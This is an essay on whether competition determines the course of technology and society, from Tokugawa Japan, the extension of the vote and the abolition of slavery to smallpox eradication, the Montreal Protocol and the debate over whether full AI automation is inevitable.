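Dafoe's main case is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from 1603 to 1868. They restricted foreign trade and put samurai at the top of society. Dafoe says they also gathered the gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make guns, until the country had lost the technology. This is an exaggeration, because villagers kept many matchlock guns to protect their crops from animals, and gunsmiths went on making them. But two centuries of peace had left the shoguns with little reason to improve their weapons, and by 1850 Japanese guns were far behind European ones.

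In July 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry of the US Navy arrived near Edo, now Tokyo, with four warships, two of them steamers. He demanded that Japan open its ports and said he would return for an answer. He came back the next year with more ships, and the shogunate signed a treaty.

Later events fit the theory very well. Two of the domains most hostile to foreigners, Satsuma and Chōshū, fought Western warships in 1863 and 1864 and lost. They then bought Western weapons, and in 1868 their samurai led the overthrow of the shogunate. Within ten years, the samurai had lost their own privileges. The new government abolished the domains in 1871, introduced conscription in 1873 and stopped paying the samurai their hereditary stipends in 1876. When samurai in Satsuma rebelled the following year, an army made up largely of conscripts defeated them.

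Japan is a very clear case, but it is only one. The sea barrier gave it an unusual amount of time to choose, while most countries had no such interval between ignoring a technology and being forced to adopt it. *Guns and Government* (2017), which compares Japan with Europe, also suggests that determinist accounts of gunpowder are popular partly because they are simple, and that their critics have not agreed on an alternative.

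### Does rivalry spread technology?

Milner and Solstad ran a broader test in *Technological Change and the International System*, tracking 20 technologies in nearly 160 countries from 1820 to 2008. Most were civilian, such as railways, telephones and tractors. They reasoned that established businesses usually lobby against new technology, and that a government is more willing to overrule them when it fears other states. They expected rivalry to be strongest when power is spread evenly, because more countries then have a realistic chance of winning a dispute.

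They measured how unevenly power was spread with a standard index. If there are *n* states and *s* is each state's share of the world's power:

concentration = √[(sum of *s*² − 1/*n*) / (1 − 1/*n*)]

The index is 0 if all states are equally powerful and 1 if one state has all the power. Four states with shares of 70, 10, 10 and 10 per cent score 0.6, while shares of 40, 20, 20 and 20 per cent score 0.2. "Power" here is an average of six measures, including population, military spending and energy use.

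Countries adopted technology faster when power was less concentrated. Use per person of a typical technology grew by 4.26 per cent a year when concentration was average, and by 5.6 per cent when it was one standard deviation lower. Leaving out televisions and cash machines, which are of little use against an enemy, made the link about 20 per cent stronger. Changes in concentration also tended to come before changes in adoption, but not the other way round.

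Although there are more than 80,000 observations, concentration has only one value a year, so the result depends on 188 years of a single world history. Analysing those 188 years directly gives a similar estimate, but that estimate falls by about a third after allowing for the worldwide spread of democracy. Other changes over the same period could account for more of it.

Sweden shows how the mechanism might work. Its parliament had debated and rejected state funding for railways for more than 25 years, partly over fears that trains would spread cholera. Private attempts had also failed. Parliament agreed to pay soon after the Crimean War broke out in October 1853. Johan August Gripenstedt, later the finance minister, compared railways to fortifications. By the early 1870s, nearly 15 per cent of government revenue went to railway construction. The index had fallen by only a third of a standard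 deviation in the years before the war, so Sweden is stronger evidence that governments act when war frightens them than that they respond to the overall balance of power.

Swedish farmers and travellers got cheap rail transport because politicians were worried about Russia. They were fortunate that trains that could move troops could also carry grain. Military rivalry between states also led to nerve gas and nuclear weapons.

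### How much does competition leave open?

Social constructivists reply that "adopt or lose" leaves out most of the interesting choices. Japan needed a modern army, but nothing forced it to make the emperor the centre of politics, or to model its navy on Britain's and its constitution largely on Prussia's. Who gains from a technology may depend on such choices.

After the Second World War, American engineers had two ways to automate machine tools. One recorded a skilled machinist's movements and played them back. The other, numerical control, followed a program that could be written in an office. In *Forces of Production* (1984), the historian David Noble argued that managers and the US Air Force preferred numerical control partly because it moved power from the shop floor to the office. His critics point out that it was also better at making the complicated shapes that aircraft needed. If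 both are right, competition explains why factories automated but only partly explains which method they chose.

Dotson (2015) adds that the belief that some technologies are unavoidable is antidemocratic, and a company that wants to avoid regulation certainly has an interest in spreading it. These points don't refute Dafoe's theory, which predicts that groups have little freedom where a choice would make them much weaker than their rivals, and a lot where it wouldn't affect their strength. The shape of a constitution, or who controls a lathe, may often have no such effect. But we can't tell from the theory in advance how much a choice must weaken a group before it loses out to its rivals. Japan, for example, kept its old way of life for two and a half centuries.

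### Why elites shared power

Voting rights are one of the most important gains of the industrial age, but competition seems at first to explain them poorly, because people with power seldom give it away. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson have tried to explain why European elites gave up power by extending the vote in the nineteenth century.

If the poor are close to revolt, the rich can promise them higher wages or cheaper bread, but the poor know that the rich may break the promise once the threat has passed. Giving the poor the vote makes the promise credible, because voters can defend their gains later. In Britain, the Reform Act of 1832 raised the electorate from about 490,000 to 810,000 after serious riots, and the Act of 1867 raised it from 1.4 million to 2.5 million. Earl Grey, the prime minister in 1832, said he wanted reform to prevent revolution.

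Elites had feared revolt before, so the theory also has to explain why they had so often chosen repression. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that industry made sharing power less risky for elites and repression more damaging. Voters can divide a landed estate quite easily, but a divided factory may produce nothing, and its owner can threaten to invest elsewhere. Strikes and riots also do more damage in an industrial city than in a scattered countryside.

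In a made-up example, democracy would cost landowners 60 per cent of their income and repression would cost them 20 per cent, so they choose repression. Democracy would cost factory owners only 10 per cent and repression would still cost 20, so they accept democracy even if they don't care about fairness.

*Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026) reviews such theories and adds two other incentives. Governments needed millions of willing soldiers and taxpayers, and many European countries extended the vote around the time of major wars. Employers needed educated workers, so they objected less to public schools. But von Knebel notes that schools take decades to yield a return and benefit all employers, so no single factory owner had much reason to pay for them.

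He concludes that democracy arose more from the needs of elites than from progress towards justice. That conclusion partly reflects his choice to study transitions that rulers started or helped along, and to leave out revolutions. A study that began with revolutions would probably find a larger role for ordinary people.

Chance may also have mattered more than these theories allow. The political scientist Daniel Deudney argues that democracy survived the twentieth century mainly because of American power. By 1941 Germany had conquered most of the democracies of continental Europe. If the largest industrial country had been a dictatorship, industry might now seem to favour dictatorship. It therefore seems less likely that democracy would recur in most reruns of history.

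### What automation would change

Ben Garfinkel, the AI governance researcher who questioned the smooth growth curve, thinks democracy will probably recede over the next few centuries. States have existed for about 5,000 years, and dictatorship was normal in nearly all of them until about 200 years ago. Some Greek cities were close to democratic for a couple of centuries, but that trend reversed.

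His second argument applies Acemoglu and Robinson's theory to a world where machines do nearly all the work. Strikes would then threaten nobody, and if machines could also put down protests, repression would cost the elite little. Most people might live on welfare payments, which would give them a strong reason to vote for heavy taxes on the owners of the machines. In the made-up example, democracy might now cost the elite 60 per cent of its income and repression only 2 per cent. Researchers who discuss this risk for people in general call it gradual disempowerment.

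The historical argument is weaker than the economic one. Christianity and Islam have kept spreading for far longer than two centuries, and nobody has counted how many 200-year trends last and how many reverse. Garfinkel agrees that such a count would be useful.

The economic argument depends on a theory that leaves out culture and fits some countries poorly. Keeping a democracy is also different from creating one. An elite in 1830 could refuse to share power, but an elite in a working democracy would have to take power from voters, courts and officials who already have it. Those voters could also tax or regulate the machines. This is a reason for hope, though it depends on voters acting before they lose their jobs.

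### Did workers win the gains themselves?

In *Power and Progress* (2023), Acemoglu and Simon Johnson put much more weight on struggle. They argue that new technology does not automatically make most people better off. In medieval Europe, better mills and ploughs raised output, but lords and the Church took much of the extra and spent some of it on cathedrals. In their view, workers gain only when technology creates new tasks for them as well as replacing old ones, and when they have enough power to claim a share. British workers had both in the later nineteenth century, when railways and engineering created new kinds of jobs and workers gained power through unions and wider voting rights.

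The timing supports only part of this. In Allen's figures, wages began to rise steadily around the 1840s. Most working men could not vote until 1867 or later. Unions did not gain secure legal status until 1871, and in 1888 only about one worker in 20 belonged to one, so they can hardly have started the rise. Allen attributes it to rising profits, which paid for more investment until there was enough capital to employ everyone at better wages.

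Other gains are much harder to explain without reformers. Mill owners did not have to limit the working day of women and teenagers to ten hours until Parliament required it in 1847, after a campaign of more than 15 years. Life expectancy in the big cities improved substantially only from about the 1870s, when councils answering to a larger electorate began to spend heavily on water and sewers. Wages had been rising for decades by then, so higher pay was not enough to make the cities healthy.

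The Chartists, a mass movement of British workers, came closer than the inventors did to steering progress deliberately. Their charter of 1838 made six demands, including a secret ballot and votes for all men. Parliament rejected their petitions three times, and the movement had collapsed by the 1850s, but five of the six demands had become law by 1918. Acemoglu and Robinson could reply that the incentives had changed in the meantime.

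Incentives and struggle are compatible explanations, because popular struggle was itself one of the elite's incentives. In 1883 the German chancellor Otto von Bismarck, who was no democrat, introduced sickness insurance for workers partly to draw them away from the socialists. He acted from self-interest, but he would have had less reason to act without an organised socialist party. The most reasonable view is that industry made elites more willing to make concessions, but people still had to press for them. Campaigners could not have won the same concessions from landowners in 1500, and without campaigns, industrial owners would have made them later or less generously.

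### The Darwinian honeymoon

If people benefited largely because incentives favoured them, incentives could also reverse those gains. The term "Darwinian honeymoon", from a 2026 argument, describes the period when such incentives still benefit people. On this view, whatever is best at growing and spreading tends to take over. At first, the easiest way to grow is to use agents who already exist and give them what they want, so those agents do well. As the process improves, it leads to more efficient arrangements in which their wishes no longer matter.

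The argument's main example is the chicken. People domesticated it from the red junglefowl of South-East Asia, probably around 1500 BC, according to a 2022 re-examination of early bones. For most of the time since, chickens foraged around villages and got some food and protection from people. Julius Caesar reported that the Britons kept hens but thought it wrong to eat them. Farmers who wanted healthy chickens had to let them live fairly naturally, because birds packed together indoors fell ill.

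Twentieth-century science removed those limits. With vitamin D in their feed, birds no longer needed sunlight, and vaccines and antibiotics made crowding possible. Breeders also changed the birds. In a Canadian experiment, chickens of a 1957 breed weighed 0.9 kg at eight weeks, while chickens of a 2005 breed given the same feed weighed 4.2 kg. In a 2008 British study of 51,000 chickens raised for meat, more than a quarter walked badly by about 40 days old. People now kill more than 70 billion chickens a year, and hatcheries kill billions of male chicks soon after hatching because they will never lay eggs.

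The second half of the story is therefore well documented, but the first half is much less certain. Nobody counted the world's chickens in 1700, so claims about how much their numbers had grown by then are guesses. Nobody knows how pleasant life in a medieval farmyard was, either. Still, chickens had a honeymoon if a village hen lived better than a modern broiler, which seems likely.

The most obvious objection is that humans have far more power than chickens. Chickens could not strike, vote, own farms or understand what was happening to them. Humans run the economy that would supposedly harm them, and they have sometimes restrained it even to protect chickens. The European Union, for example, banned barren battery cages from 2012, although eggs from caged hens were cheaper. Farming and early industry may have made many people worse off, but some people were always in charge.

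That objection is strong as long as humans keep their power, which Garfinkel doubts. Human control would also not protect most individuals, just as it did not protect the pharaohs' subjects. The chicken's history cannot show that the same thing will happen to people, but it does show that centuries of good treatment are weak evidence about what happens once that treatment stops being useful. Two hundred years of rising living standards are similarly weak evidence about an economy that does not need workers, because workers were needed throughout that period.

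### Too little competition?

The economist Robin Hanson worries that harmful cultural changes are now less likely to be weeded out. He thinks cultures used to stay healthy because there were thousands of them, and bad ones starved, lost wars or died out. Today there are far fewer distinct cultures, they copy each other, and peace and wealth keep even badly run ones alive, while people change their values faster than ever. Hanson calls the result cultural drift. His main evidence is the birth rate, which in more than half of all countries is now too low to keep the population from eventually shrinking.

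The Price equation splits cultural change into selection between cultures and alteration within them. If selection weakens, alteration dominates, and nothing guarantees that the alterations are improvements. Luck also matters more when there are fewer cultures. If 10,000 cultures drift randomly and independently, most of the changes cancel out, and the average moves only about a hundredth as far as a typical culture does. With 16 cultures, it moves about a quarter as far.

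One objection is that selection can happen without whole cultures dying out. People can drop a single bad practice and copy a better one from abroad, as Japan did after 1868, and a connected world makes that easier. Hanson could answer that people copy what is prestigious, whether or not it works. That answer seems right for values but much less so for vaccines or bridges, where failure is easy to see.

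A more basic objection is that "adaptive" means good at surviving and spreading, which is not the same as good for people. Early farming was adaptive even where it stunted children's growth. Parents who choose to have one child may be happier than their great-grandparents who had eight, and abolishing slavery would have been worthwhile even if it had weakened the countries that chose it. Some of what Hanson calls drift may be people using the freedom that weak competition gives them.

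This freedom may not last, because a culture that shrinks for long enough will be replaced by one that doesn't. Hanson expects insular religious groups with large families to inherit much of the future, and the Amish population of North America already doubles about every 20 years. If he is right, selection between cultures has slowed but not stopped, and a society that wants to keep values that lower its birth rate will need another way to sustain itself.

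## When have deliberate efforts changed the course of technology or society?

Britain gave up a large and growing business when it abolished its slave trade in 1807. No competitor forced it to, and several took over the trade it left. Since then people have set out to breed better crops, wipe out a disease, save the ozone layer and stop dangerous inventions from spreading. Some of these efforts worked, some failed, and at least one large attempt to remake a society killed tens of millions of people. To judge any such effort, we need to know what its organisers were aiming at and what would probably have happened without it.

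### The campaign against slavery

In 1787 a small group in London, mostly Quakers, founded a society to end the British trade in enslaved Africans. Many people already thought slavery was wrong, but hardly anyone had acted on it. The campaign spread quickly through pamphlets, sermons, petitions and a boycott of sugar, and Parliament banned the trade in 1807. Most campaigners expected slavery itself to fade away once no new captives arrived. When it didn't, they began to demand emancipation. An act of 1833 gradually freed about 800,000 people and paid their owners £20 million, about 40 per cent of the government's yearly spending, but gave the freed people no money.

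The historian Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that the British Parliament ended the slave trade in 1807 and slavery in 1833 mainly for economic reasons. In his account, the sugar colonies declined after American independence. With poor soil, heavy debts and a protected market, they became a burden on Britain as it industrialised and turned to free trade. He thought that a glut of sugar led to the first decision and another glut led to the second.

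Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977), using the kind of trade statistics Williams had relied on. According to The New York Review of Books, he found that the West Indies' share of British trade peaked in the early nineteenth century and began its long decline well after 1807. Kaufmann and Pape, in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, add that British colonies grew 55 per cent of the world's sugar in 1805–06, and that this share was rising. In the 35 years after abolition, sugar output fell by nearly a quarter in the British West Indies and more than tripled in rival slave economies. Much of the decline Williams described therefore seems to have resulted from abolition rather than caused it.

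Economics may still have affected the timing of abolition. The historian David Beck Ryden points out that sugar prices collapsed in 1806 because planters had produced too much, and that they then asked for subsidies. According to sehepunkte's *David Beck Ryden* (2009), a review of his book, this helped Lord Grenville persuade the House of Lords that cheap slave labour was encouraging overproduction. But the argument hardly came up in the Commons, and Ryden relies heavily on inferring unstated meaning from speeches. The glut also can't explain why Britain spent the next 60 years trying to stop other countries' slave ships.

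Kaufmann and Pape estimate that by giving up the slave trade and suppressing it elsewhere, Britain lost about 1.8 per cent of national income a year from 1808 to 1867, as well as 5,000 lives. The government spent only 0.05 per cent a year on the navy, diplomats and courts, and 0.09 per cent on compensation to slaveowners. Most of the rest is an estimate of the business Britain would have done if it had kept trading in slaves. But even a loss half that size would be hard to explain as self-interest. Kaufmann and Pape think many abolitionists cared less about foreigners than about rooting out corruption at home, and that they succeeded partly because governments sometimes needed their votes.

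Britain's naval patrols against the slave trade achieved less than their reputation suggests. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) summarises research by Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan, who found that the navy captured about 1,600 ships and freed about 150,000 people but reduced the trade only modestly. The big fall came when Brazil, the largest remaining buyer, outlawed the trade in 1850, partly under British pressure. The historian David Eltis estimated that without Britain's efforts against foreign traders, ships would have carried another 290,000 captives to the Americas between 1811 and 1860, about 13 per cent more than the roughly 2.25 million who arrived.

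### Would slavery have ended anyway?

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that slavery could well still be legal and widespread today. He relies heavily on the historian Christopher Leslie Brown, who told 80,000 Hours that he knows of no slaveholders in the Americas who gave up slavery because it was no longer profitable. Machines would not have replaced enslaved workers quickly either, since mechanical harvesting became common in the American South only after the Second World War.

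MacAskill also doubts that moral progress would have been enough to end slavery. France abolished slavery in 1794, but Napoleon restored it eight years later. Nazi Germany used about 11 million forced labourers during the Second World War.

Brown thinks an antislavery movement was unlikely to emerge at all. Before the American Revolution, British politicians had good reason not to raise an issue that could split the empire. During the quarrel with the colonies, each side blamed the other for slavery, which made it a political question. If Britain had kept the colonies, the slaveowners' lobby would have been larger. Brown thinks that once a movement existed, laws against the slave trade or slavery became far more likely.

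Wyman-McCarthy (2023), in *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future*, notes that Brown stresses how unusual the moment was, while MacAskill stresses the choices of activists. If the antislavery movement needed Britain to lose a war in America, chance gave activists an opportunity they could not have arranged. They deserve credit for using it, but a similar group in 1750 might have achieved very little.

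Abolition outside Britain also depended on British power, though not everywhere. Brown's claim in *Making Sense of Moral Change* that no country abolished slavery independently of Britain's example or force is too strong. Enslaved people in Haiti won their freedom in a revolution that began in 1791, and several northern American states had started to abolish slavery by the mid-1780s. Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)* similarly criticises MacAskill for saying little about revolts, war and the payments to slaveowners. A rebellion in Jamaica in 1831–32, for example, helped convince British politicians that keeping slavery was dangerous.

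The first mass movement against slavery arose in the first industrial country, which may not be a coincidence. Drescher found that about two-thirds of Manchester's eligible men signed the town's first petition against the slave trade in 1787. A campaign like this needed towns full of people who could read and were used to politics. Eltis adds that employers were starting to rely on wages and the desire for consumer goods, rather than force, to get people to work. These conditions might have produced an antislavery movement in another industrial country later. Brown thinks historians have not settled how abolition and industrialisation were connected.

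Abolition happened in one connected wave, so we can't count how often it would succeed in separate societies. The abolitionist campaign very probably ended British slavery decades earlier than it would otherwise have ended. In 1824 even Thomas Fowell Buxton, one of the campaign's leaders, would reportedly have been satisfied with abolition within 70 years. It is much less certain that, without the campaign, slavery would still be legal in large parts of the world today.

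### Wartime research

During the Second World War, the US government created the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) to put civilian scientists to work on military problems. Its director, the engineer Vannevar Bush, spent roughly half a billion dollars on research contracts with universities and companies. These contractors improved radar, developed a fuse that set off a shell near its target, and helped to mass-produce penicillin. Alexander Fleming had discovered penicillin in 1928, so other people would presumably have developed it eventually, but probably too late for the soldiers wounded in 1944.

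Gross and Sampat (2023), in *America, Jump-Started*, used data on every invention that OSRD paid for to test whether its contracts had lasting effects. They compared patenting before and after the war in different places and fields, such as electronics around Boston. Clusters of inventors grew faster after the war where OSRD had funded more of the work, and high-tech start-ups and jobs increased there too. These effects lasted until at least the 1970s, long after OSRD had closed. Inventors and firms seem to have attracted more inventors and firms, as in the idea feedback loop.

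OSRD chose contractors who could deliver quickly, and many of these were already strong. Comparing the same places before and after the war partly corrects for this. But the military also gave contracts to many of the same places during the Cold War, so OSRD may not deserve all the credit for their growth. Its goal was to win the war, and the new regional industry clusters were mostly a by-product.

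### The Green Revolution

The people who organised the Green Revolution aimed to feed poor countries and, in many cases, to keep them from turning communist. The Rockefeller and Ford foundations and several governments paid for international centres that bred high-yielding crops, starting with a rice institute in the Philippines in 1960. In its early years, the institute made more than 2,500 crosses between rice varieties a year, compared with a few dozen in India's entire national programme at about the same time.

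*Two Blades of Grass* (Gollin, Hansen and Wingender, 2021) measured the effects of new crop varieties in 90 developing countries. Because new varieties of different crops came out in different years, the study could compare crops that already had a new variety with crops that did not. The new varieties added as much as 1.3 percentage points a year to the growth of some crops' yields. Overall, they increased food crop yields by 44 per cent between 1965 and 2010.

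The researchers then estimated how much each country gained, using the mix of crops its farmers grew before the new varieties arrived. Countries that already grew a lot of wheat and rice gained early, while those that relied on cassava gained later. The researchers estimate that if the Green Revolution had come ten years later, average income in these countries would have been 17 per cent lower in 2010, and there would have been 223 million more people. The population would have been larger because the new crops lowered birth rates, whereas Malthus would have predicted that more food would lead to more people.

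The estimates for yields are more reliable than those for income, because much of the world's rice grows in Asia, where many economies were growing fast for other reasons. Gollin and colleagues also estimate that without any Green Revolution, incomes might be only half as high, but they admit that this is very uncertain and that it is hard to imagine nobody ever breeding better crops. A delay of ten years or more is much more plausible, since poor countries were doing little crop breeding themselves.

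### Smallpox

The World Health Organization (WHO) adopted the goal of eradicating smallpox in 1959, after a Soviet proposal the year before. *Re-assessing the Foundations* (Bhattacharya and Campani, 2020) describes the intense diplomatic negotiations involved in the decision. Progress was slow until 1967, when an intensified programme began with a ten-year deadline. *Smallpox eradication* reports an estimated 10 to 15 million cases in 44 countries that year. Health workers searched for new cases, isolated the patients and vaccinated the people around them. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977.

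Smallpox was unusually easy to eradicate. *Smallpox in the Post-Eradication Era* notes that it infects only humans, so animals could not bring it back, and that it was easy to recognise. A single dose of vaccine gave long-lasting protection and left a visible mark, so even untrained staff could check whether the vaccination had worked.

The programme still had to improve the quality of its vaccine. In *Lessons from the eradication of smallpox*, D. A. Henderson, who led the programme, recalls that perhaps 80 per cent or more of the vaccines intended for use in 1967 were seriously substandard. Independent laboratories began testing the vaccines, and by 1973 every batch met the standard. The best vaccine could survive more than a month at 37°C, which was essential in the tropics.

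The campaign to eradicate smallpox succeeded "by a very narrow margin", a veteran of the programme wrote in Healio (2013). The WHO's earlier campaign against malaria had failed so badly that member states almost rejected this one. The whole campaign cost only about $23 million a year, according to the Center for Global Development. Without it, smallpox would probably have kept declining, since rich countries had already eliminated the disease with ordinary vaccination. But nobody would have had much reason to chase the last few cases, and smallpox could easily have lasted decades longer in the poorest countries.

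### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over Antarctica had fallen by more than a third. Two years later, 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Later agreements phased out nearly all production, and every member of the United Nations has now joined the protocol.

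A few large companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the American firm DuPont alone made about a quarter. These companies could develop substitutes at a reasonable cost, especially once they knew their competitors faced the same rules. The treaty also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and a fund helped poorer countries switch.

Scientists could check the results by measuring the air. In 2018 they reported that emissions of one banned gas had risen, and others soon traced much of the increase to eastern China. The emissions then fell sharply.

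NASA researchers simulated a world without controls on CFCs and similar chemicals in 2009 and found that two-thirds of the ozone layer would have disappeared by 2065. That probably exaggerates what the Montreal Protocol achieved, because people would surely have reacted as the damage grew. The United States had already banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, before the treaty existed. But CFCs stay in the air for decades, so acting later would have left much more damage. Some of the substitutes were powerful greenhouse gases, and countries agreed in 2016 to cut those too.

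### Can people hold a technology back?

Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil run Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all work. In *The future of AI is already written* (2025), they argue that people can give up a technology when a substitute works about as well, but can only delay one that offers a quick and overwhelming advantage.

| Technology | Attempt at restraint | What happened | Main substitute |
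|---|---|---|---|
| Textile machinery | British export ban, 1774–1843 | Spread abroad after some delay | Slower hand tools |
| Nuclear weapons | Treaty of 1968 | Spread slowly, to nine states so far | Protection by an ally |
| Biological weapons | Treaty of 1972 | US programme ended, Soviet one grew in secret | Nuclear weapons |
| Nuclear power | US regulation and public opposition, mainly since the 1970s | Few new American reactors | Coal and gas |
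| Strong encryption | US export controls, largely lifted by 2000 | Spread after some delay | None |
| Human cloning | Bans in many countries since the late 1990s | No confirmed birth | Other fertility treatments |

Some technologies have been hard to contain. Samuel Slater memorised how English cotton machinery worked, sailed to America in 1789 and helped to build a successful mill there. Encryption software was even harder to contain because anyone could copy it for almost nothing. American officials investigated Phil Zimmermann for three years after his encryption program spread around the world, then dropped the case.

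Nuclear power is a weak example of restraint. American utilities were already cancelling reactors before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, partly because demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had expected. The ban on human cloning is too recent to prove much. As Barnett and colleagues point out, cloning would take many decades to give a country any real advantage, so nobody has had a strong reason to break the ban.

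Nuclear weapons are a bigger problem for their view. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. Only nine have them today, although countries such as Germany and Japan could have built them long ago. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. Inspections helped, and so did American promises to defend allies, who then had less need for their own bombs. Restraint did not abolish these weapons, but it seems to have greatly limited how many governments have them.

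Luke Drago, who co-founded another AI company, makes a more general objection in *Technocalvinism*. He argues that nothing could disprove the theory if its supporters decide afterwards which technologies offered a decisive advantage, because they can always say that a technology people gave up wasn't important enough. This is a good reason to prefer cases like nuclear weapons, whose importance was obvious beforehand.

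Biological weapons show how badly restraint can fail without checks. President Nixon ended the American programme in 1969, partly because the United States already had nuclear weapons and did not want to encourage other countries to develop a cheaper weapon that could kill as many people. A 1972 treaty banned biological weapons but did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and secretly expanded its own programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992. According to Ken Alibek, a former leader of the programme, it also produced tons of smallpox virus, although the Soviet Union had proposed eradicating the disease.

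### The Great Leap Forward

In 1958 Mao Zedong launched the Great Leap Forward to turn China into an industrial power within a few years. He wanted the country to overtake Britain in steel production within 15 years. Officials moved hundreds of millions of peasants into communes, and many had to leave the fields to work at small furnaces, where much of the steel they made was useless.

Local officials who reported poor harvests risked punishment, so they exaggerated. The government claimed a grain harvest of 375 million tonnes for 1958, but the real figure was about 200 million. It then took grain from villages as if the higher figure were true, and exported more than 4 million tonnes in 1959 while people starved. Estimates of the deaths range from about 15 million to 45 million. Bad weather made things worse, but Chinese harvests had been growing before 1958, and a famine of this size, which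 Mao did not intend, was very unlikely without his policies.

People remember this failure because it was so terrible, but they forget most failed efforts, which makes it hard to learn from the successes. Suppose 100 campaigns try to change the world, 80 of them have a determined leader, and ten succeed. If eight of those ten had a determined leader, a historian who studied only the successes might conclude that determination caused them. But 72 of the 90 failures had one too, so the success rate was 10% with or without a determined leader.

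A fairer method is to list the attempts before looking at the results. Over the past century or so, international campaigns have tried to eradicate at least seven human diseases, including hookworm, yellow fever, malaria and polio. So far they have eradicated only smallpox, though they are close with Guinea worm.

### Conditions for success

The successes differed from the failures in verification, not in having a measurable goal. The smallpox campaign, the Montreal Protocol and the Great Leap Forward all had one. But independent laboratories tested the smallpox vaccine, and scientists in many countries could measure CFCs in the air, while Mao relied on reports from officials who were afraid of him. The treaty on biological weapons also had a clear goal, but nobody could check whether the Soviet Union was keeping to it.

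Deliberate efforts are also more likely to succeed when only a few people or organisations have to change what they do. A handful of chemical companies could end most CFC production, and a nuclear weapons programme needs large plants that inspectors can look for. Encryption software was harder to control because anyone with a computer could copy it. But the number of actors matters less when they have little reason to cheat. Dozens of countries had to cooperate to eradicate smallpox, and none wanted to keep the disease.

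Cheap substitutes make cooperation much easier, and people can sometimes create them deliberately. Drago's best example is renewable energy, which governments subsidised for decades before it could compete with coal and gas. Solar power would probably have become cheap eventually even without subsidies, because satellites and remote buildings needed it, but the subsidies created a much larger market and brought prices down sooner.

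Abolition is the major exception. Sugar planters had no cheap substitute for enslaved workers, and thousands of merchants and planters in several countries had strong reasons to evade a ban. Britain still succeeded because it had the world's most powerful navy and enough voters who wanted to continue, even though the effort took 60 years and made their sugar more expensive.

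## Is the course of AI already fixed?

People have usually managed to hold a technology back when they had a good substitute for it. Barnett and colleagues, the founders of Mechanize, think nothing can substitute for AI that does all human work, so such AI will arrive whatever anyone chooses. They compare humanity to a stream running into a valley, where barriers can slow the water but not stop it from reaching the valley floor.

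Mechanize makes money by helping AI companies automate jobs, and the essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply. The company's founders gain if engineers believe them, which is a good reason to check the argument but doesn't make it wrong.

The essay, published in October 2025, makes five main claims:

1. Technologies appear soon after they become possible, because each one depends on earlier ones.
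2. When a technology offers a large, quick advantage that nothing else can match, competition defeats any attempt to give it up.
3. AI that replaces workers completely will have that kind of advantage over AI that only helps them.
4. Full automation will therefore come, although people may be able to delay it.
5. Its benefits will far exceed its costs, so people should hasten it.

The prediction that full automation will come follows fairly well from the claims before it. The advice to speed up automation needs its own argument, and Barnett and colleagues give it only a few short paragraphs.

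### How long did GPT-4 have to wait?

Barnett and colleagues begin with multiple discovery. For example, Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain first ran their jet engines within about a month of each other in 1937. But such a coincidence is weak evidence about how long inventions are usually delayed.

Their example from AI is GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. They infer from the revenue of the chipmaker Nvidia that enough computing power to train such a model existed only from around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022.

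A two-year wait is short, which fits Dafoe's view that the cost of computing set the period in which the breakthrough would come. But it is a single case, chosen after it had succeeded. A fairer test would be to list many technologies, work out when each became possible, and count how long people then took to make it. Some waits would be very long. Drago points out that in the second century BC the Greeks built a primitive mechanical computer for tracking the heavens, and that nobody built anything similarly complex until at least the fourteenth century AD.

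Somebody also has to pay for the computing power. Drago thinks a few decisions that made little commercial sense at the time brought general AI decades closer. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, instead of keeping it secret. Donors promised OpenAI a billion dollars without expecting a return. OpenAI released ChatGPT although most people there did not expect it to succeed.

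Without OpenAI, models like GPT-4 would probably have arrived later, but not decades later. Google and Anthropic both released models roughly as good within about a year, so they can't have been far behind. But they had seen ChatGPT succeed, and investors were suddenly eager to pay for more chips. Without OpenAI, the wait might have been several years longer. Those years would be a long time for anyone trying to make AI safe, even though they hardly matter to a forecast of the next century.

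### Would AI that replaces workers win?

Barnett and colleagues compare two ways of cleaning a room to show why full automation will win. A person with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, while a company with a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms at once with nobody there.

Full automation will probably win in the long run wherever only cost and speed matter. Suppose a job takes a person 20 hours, and machines learn to do 19 of those hours' work almost instantly. The person can now finish at most 20 times as many jobs, however fast the machines become. A rival who automates the last hour as well has no such limit. Full automation is less certain to win in work such as judging a criminal trial, where people may insist on a human even if a machine is cheaper.

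Drago hopes AI built to assist people can stay competitive for a long time. He expects workers who face automation to pay for tools that keep them useful, just as the popularity of fast food helps sell weight-loss drugs. But he admits this market might not last, because people who have lost their jobs can't buy much.

He also thinks that a few talented researchers could change the direction of the field by refusing to work on full automation. He says so few people can improve the best models that Meta offered one of them a billion dollars and was turned down. This argument was stronger in 2025 than it is now, because a few refusals matter less as AI does more of the research. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, recently studied Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models at certain well-defined tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. According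 to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, METR's researchers thought that help from AI was a large part of the reason.

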